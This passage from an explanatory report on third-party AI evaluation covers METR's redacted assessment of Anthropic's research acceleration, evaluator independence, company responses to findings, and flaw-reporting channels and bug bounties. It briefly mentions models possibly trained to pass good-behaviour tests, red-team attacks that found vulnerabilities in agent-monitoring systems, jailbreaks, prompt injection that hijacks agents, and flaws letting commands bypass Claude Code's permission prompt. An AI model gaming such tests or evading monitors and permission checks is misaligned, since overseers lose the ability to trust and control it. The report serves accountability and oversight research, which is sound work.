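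METR's team had far more to work with than an outsider would. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks. The team conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly for analysing the data.

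METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

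#### What a reader can still conclude

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of a benchmark index that combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did at the earlier pace (interval 18 to 34 months).

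The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

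Unreleased models also matter to the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Readers must take Anthropic's word for those scores because they cannot test the models themselves.

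They have even less evidence of how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR guessed about 80% but said it was substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's help would be 1.2 times the old one. Outsiders have an even harder time assessing whether the speed-up will continue because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

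Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models are improving faster on the company's own index. They have to rely more on METR's judgement to accept its overall estimate of a doubling and its view of the causes. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR saw the confidential evidence before reaching its conclusions, but the redactions prevented everyone else from checking it. This is a serious loss, because another expert might have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

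Anthropic allowed METR to publish a conclusion that was in tension with its own statement in August, which suggests that it was not simply suppressing inconvenient findings. However, Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors might welcome news that its models were improving quickly, so a finding that Anthropic had neglected safety would better test its willingness to let unwelcome conclusions be published.

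### How much a redaction statement helps

METR attaches a redaction statement to each of these reports, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation. The statements on four of its 2026 reports contain quite different information.

| METR report | What the company could do | What the redaction statement tells readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, on four companies | Redact or anonymise its own information, or withdraw | Nothing else important to METR's conclusions is missing, except where noted |
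| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Redact anything or veto publication | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research | Redact non-public information | The review describes every redaction important to METR's conclusions |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

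Suppose companies remove important evidence from 20 of every 100 reports. If evaluators cannot mention the removals, readers have to treat all 100 reports with the same suspicion. Truthful statements from evaluators about whether important evidence was removed would let readers rely on the other 80 as complete and know which 20 to treat with more caution.

In the acceleration assessment, METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the statement and the table, readers might have assumed that the benchmark index was the main basis for METR's conclusion, and dismissed the estimate because the index gives such varied results. They now know that METR relied more on other evidence, but not how strong that evidence was. METR says that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

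The statements also depend on METR's judgement of what is important, and an evaluator can make such statements only if its agreement allows them. Anthropic gave METR that right for this assessment. Any embedded evaluator should have at least this right, because the statements reveal no trade secrets and prevent the company from making important cuts without readers knowing.

It would be better still if someone else could examine the full evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but thinks Congress should want to see the full version, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could also read the redacted material and publish a short note on whether it agreed with METR. Redactions could also have a time limit, since secrets about training lose much of their value once rivals have caught up. Evidence that could help an attacker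 might have to stay confidential for longer.

### Can an evaluator be independent of a company it needs?

METR relies on companies' goodwill, which it had to weigh in the Hugging Face investigation. In the four-company trial, this reliance was one reason METR let the companies withdraw silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but evaluators may demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise.

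METR's work often depends on a developer's cooperation. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, it carried out 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose makers had published the weights. METR needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model whose weights are secret.

Critics also point to personal and financial ties. When METR became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, one critic argued that it was not really independent, because its parent organisation had received grants recommended by a foundation whose co-chief executive was married to a founder of Anthropic. According to Chan and Huamani, METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and relies on donations. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This funding should make free access to companies' models less important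 to METR's survival, but its effect on METR's independence depends on who the donors are.

METR has still criticised Anthropic. It called the evidence in the February report inadequate, and said that the models covered in the August report might already have crossed a warning threshold. These criticisms are better evidence of independence than a contractual promise, although they cannot show what METR chose to leave out.

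Another objection is that access alone does not produce good evidence. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face has discussed becoming one of Anthropic's evaluators, and that its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too. An embedded evaluator who interviews staff and reads internal messages may reach a sound conclusion, but nobody can repeat the work unless the evaluator records the method and the company preserves the data.

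Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot criticise the methods, and the field will struggle to develop standards. This objection is stronger than mistrust of a particular evaluator, because even an honest and well-funded one could use a poor method.

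People with confidential access can still find faults that outsiders would have almost no chance of finding. In early 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Publishing every detail of such weaknesses would be unsafe, at least until the company fixes them, but outsiders learn more from a short report that they existed than from a company's assurance that it monitors its agents.

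Cotra's objection applies more to broad judgements about risk, where a reader needs to see the reasoning. METR now proposes that developers work with it to publish evidence on three subjects: misbehaviour by models inside the company, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. If several developers answered the same questions, researchers could compare the methods and the gaps, which they can't do when each company privately agrees on a different scope. Common questions would not settle what a company may redact.

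## Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An outside evaluator who finds a dangerous weakness in a model cannot repair it. The finding has to go back into the company and reach someone with authority to change the model, add a safeguard or restrict access. Stephen Casper, the lead author of the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies make such changes. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, came out in November 2026. (The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard.)

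### What the public record shows

Casper's group narrowed down the findings in stages.

1. They collected 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.
2. They kept 211 adverse findings. Each was empirical, concerned a model or developer they could identify, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of frontier developers' own published safety frameworks.
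3. They applied criteria for significant risk, which they had defined beforehand. 179 findings met them.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response. This meant a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed.

They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had documented some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

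A company that thanked the evaluators and promised to investigate would fail this demanding test, as would one that repaired its model without saying why. Developers can less easily dismiss the hazards as trivial because the study uses their own frameworks. But those frameworks concentrate on severe risks, so the study probably provides little evidence about how companies respond to findings of discrimination.

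### Silence and inaction

A company may have fixed a weakness quietly because describing the repair would help attackers. It may have replaced the model before anyone wrote about the old one. It may also have rejected the finding for a good reason, which the study does not count as a response. Companies also had less than six months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. The true share of significant findings that led to a repair could therefore be well above 14%. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the share would be 57%.

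Other research that relies on public documents has the same difficulty. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, warns that it has probably underestimated what the companies do. Public statements can also make a company seem to do more than it does, since, as the study notes, a company can acknowledge a risk without doing anything effective about it. The study suggests interviewing companies and collecting incident reports and enforcement actions.

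To check whether a company acted on a particular finding, the best first step is to repeat the original test on the current model. If the model still has the weakness, the company has not fixed it, even if it has announced a fix. If the weakness is gone, a general improvement in training may have removed it by accident, so an examiner would need the company's dated records to see whether anyone received the finding and changed something because of it.

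Embedded evaluators are well placed to check those records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that they publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with a guarantee that developers cannot block their findings. Detailed reports help readers judge whether a proposed repair addresses the problem, but they take more work to write and could expose weaknesses to attackers.

Casper's group compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. An easy first step would be to require AI developers to respond to findings, as the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to respond to their auditors' recommendations. Outsiders could then at least tell whether a developer disputed a finding or ignored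 it.

### Findings that changed products

Publicity has led companies to change their products. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis software from companies including IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on a diverse set of faces. The software guessed people's gender from photographs, and its accuracy differed greatly between demographic groups.

*Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, examined what happened after an audit publicly named the companies. Companies that had already been audited had smaller gaps between groups than those that had not. *Saving Face* (2020) found the same pattern with a different set of faces. Amazon and Microsoft had both released updated software after public audits of how it classified gender, and their gaps were smaller on that task than on any other tested.

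That last result may mean that the companies improved only what auditors had measured. If so, an auditor who repeats the same test could report success while similar faults remain elsewhere. The comparison also doesn't fully establish what caused the improvements, because auditors tend to choose prominent companies, which may have had more engineers to spare.

Twitter made a more drastic change. Outside researchers and its own staff both confirmed that the software it used to crop pictures was more likely to show white faces. Twitter acknowledged the bias and stopped using the software for most image previews. Removing a feature is easier to verify than retraining a model, because any user can see that it's gone.

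Recent fixes are harder to trace to a particular outside finding. In a bug bounty policy dated May 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was working on a general fix for flaws that let commands bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. The policy does not identify the reports that prompted this work. OpenAI announced better monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, but it had run its own investigation alongside METR and Redwood's, so an outsider cannot tell how much METR and Redwood's findings contributed.

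### Finding somebody to tell

Researchers and ordinary users notice many flaws that never become part of an evaluation report, and they need somewhere to send them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among companies that supply models, only 8% lacked a channel.

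Even companies with a channel often exclude flaws peculiar to AI. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine of the policies' mentions of it. But jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, were in scope in only three of 11 mentions, and hallucinations, or invented facts, in one of seven. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, while companies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

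*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Many AI researchers did not know that the developers' channels existed. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

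### One report from submission to closure

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, to deal with these problems. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including those unrelated to security, an approach that draws on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows people only the questions relevant to their case.

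Suppose the researcher studying dieting advice finds that chatbots from three companies give unsafe answers to teenagers more often than to adults. Here is what could happen after she reports this.

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She answers no to all three, so the form treats the flaw as a hazard. A yes to the third would have stopped the report and directed her to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.
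2. She identifies each chatbot and its version, and says how she reached it and from which country.
3. She describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it, and rates its severity separately for one person and for society.
4. She attaches her evidence and says when she intends to publish.
5. The form produces a report that software can also read, and suggests where to send it. She sends it to all three developers and an incident database.
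6. Each developer acknowledges the report, looks for earlier reports of the same flaw and tries to reproduce it. It then passes the report to a team that can change the chatbot.
7. Each developer makes a repair or explains why it will not.
8. She repeats her conversations with the changed chatbots.
9. She publishes the original result, the developers' answers and the result of the second test.

FLARE-AI handles the first five steps. It can relay progress updates if a developer connects its own systems, but it cannot make the developer investigate or repair anything. Investigation and repair still depend on the developer's internal escalation.

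Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations promised to accept reports through the system. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. A report on a standard form can still be inaccurate. The sample report in their paper lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system, but describes an attack that extracted weights from ada and babbage, two other OpenAI models. A developer would have to ask the sender which models were affected.

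### How security flaws differ

Software companies have had about three decades to develop coordinated disclosure, the practice of agreeing on a delay before a flaw is published. Known flaws get public identification numbers, so everyone can tell which one a repair addresses. If a flaw affects several companies, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and help them agree on a publication date. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process. Research cited by Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up repairs.

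AI flaws fit this system badly, partly because they are harder to reproduce than ordinary security flaws, which an engineer can often confirm by following the reporter's instructions once. If a question about dieting draws an unsafe answer 14% of the time, an engineer who asks it once has an 86% chance of missing the problem. Asking it 20 times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.86²⁰).

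Closing the report is harder for the same reason. If the researcher repeats 1,000 teenage conversations after a repair and the share of unsafe answers falls from 14% to 10%, she can conclude that the chatbot improved, but someone still has to decide whether 10% counts as fixed. Developers can also change a model on their own servers without giving it a new version number, so she can't be sure what she is testing.

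### Who accepts more than security flaws

The largest American developers now have channels for some of these problems. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of risks that are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers risks such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI accepts only in private programmes on particular dangers. One of these pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different questions) that defeats OpenAI's biosafety test.

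The dieting report might not qualify for OpenAI's public programme. The company considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A higher rate of bad advice to teenagers could well be harmful, but no single step may be enough to correct it.

Anthropic's bug bounty covers flaws in its code and infrastructure, and the policy directs concerns about a model's answers to a separate email address, which would accept the dieting report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days but sets no such deadline for messages to that address. Anthropic also has a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, according to its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, and a programme that pays up to $35,000 for them.

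Participants in the paid programme must sign a confidentiality agreement. The terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* bar them from revealing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been resolved. Secrecy makes sense while the jailbreak works, but afterwards it mainly prevents outsiders from learning that Anthropic fixed something, which makes the company look less responsive when researchers count public responses.

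The security programme is more open, since Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and lets them report similar flaws to other companies. But researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before revealing anything about the flaw in its own products, and the policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to reply.

Google's reward programme for AI products excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions planted in the text a model reads) and alignment problems, but Google still encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. This seems reasonable, because a company can read a report without paying for it.

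### Volume, duplicates and weak reports

Companies have practical reasons for narrow rules. AI tools that quickly search code for flaws have caused a surge in reports to Google, many of them poor or describing flaws that nobody could exploit. Google responded by rewarding quality and real impact over volume in its Android and Chrome programmes, according to *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close unverified AI-written reports. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause.

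Some exclusions also reflect real doubt about what a company could do. Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently. It is fair to refuse a reward for reporting one rude answer on these grounds, but they are weak reasons to ignore a study of 2,000 conversations, because it measures how often the problem occurs.

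Evaluators can produce weak findings too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests may reveal little about a model that works as an agent. A developer that rejects a finding for this reason could publish its objection so that the evaluators can answer it or improve the test.

Making reports easier to send could add to the companies' workload. If 50 people notice the same jailbreak and each reports it to six developers, those developers will receive 300 reports about one flaw. Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted foresaw this and suggested software that groups reports by meaning, since two people rarely use the same prompt. Grouping would also preserve the number of reports, which is useful because 50 independent reports suggest that ordinary users are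 running into the flaw. A company could close 49 of them as duplicates and still tell all 50 people when it has fixed the problem.
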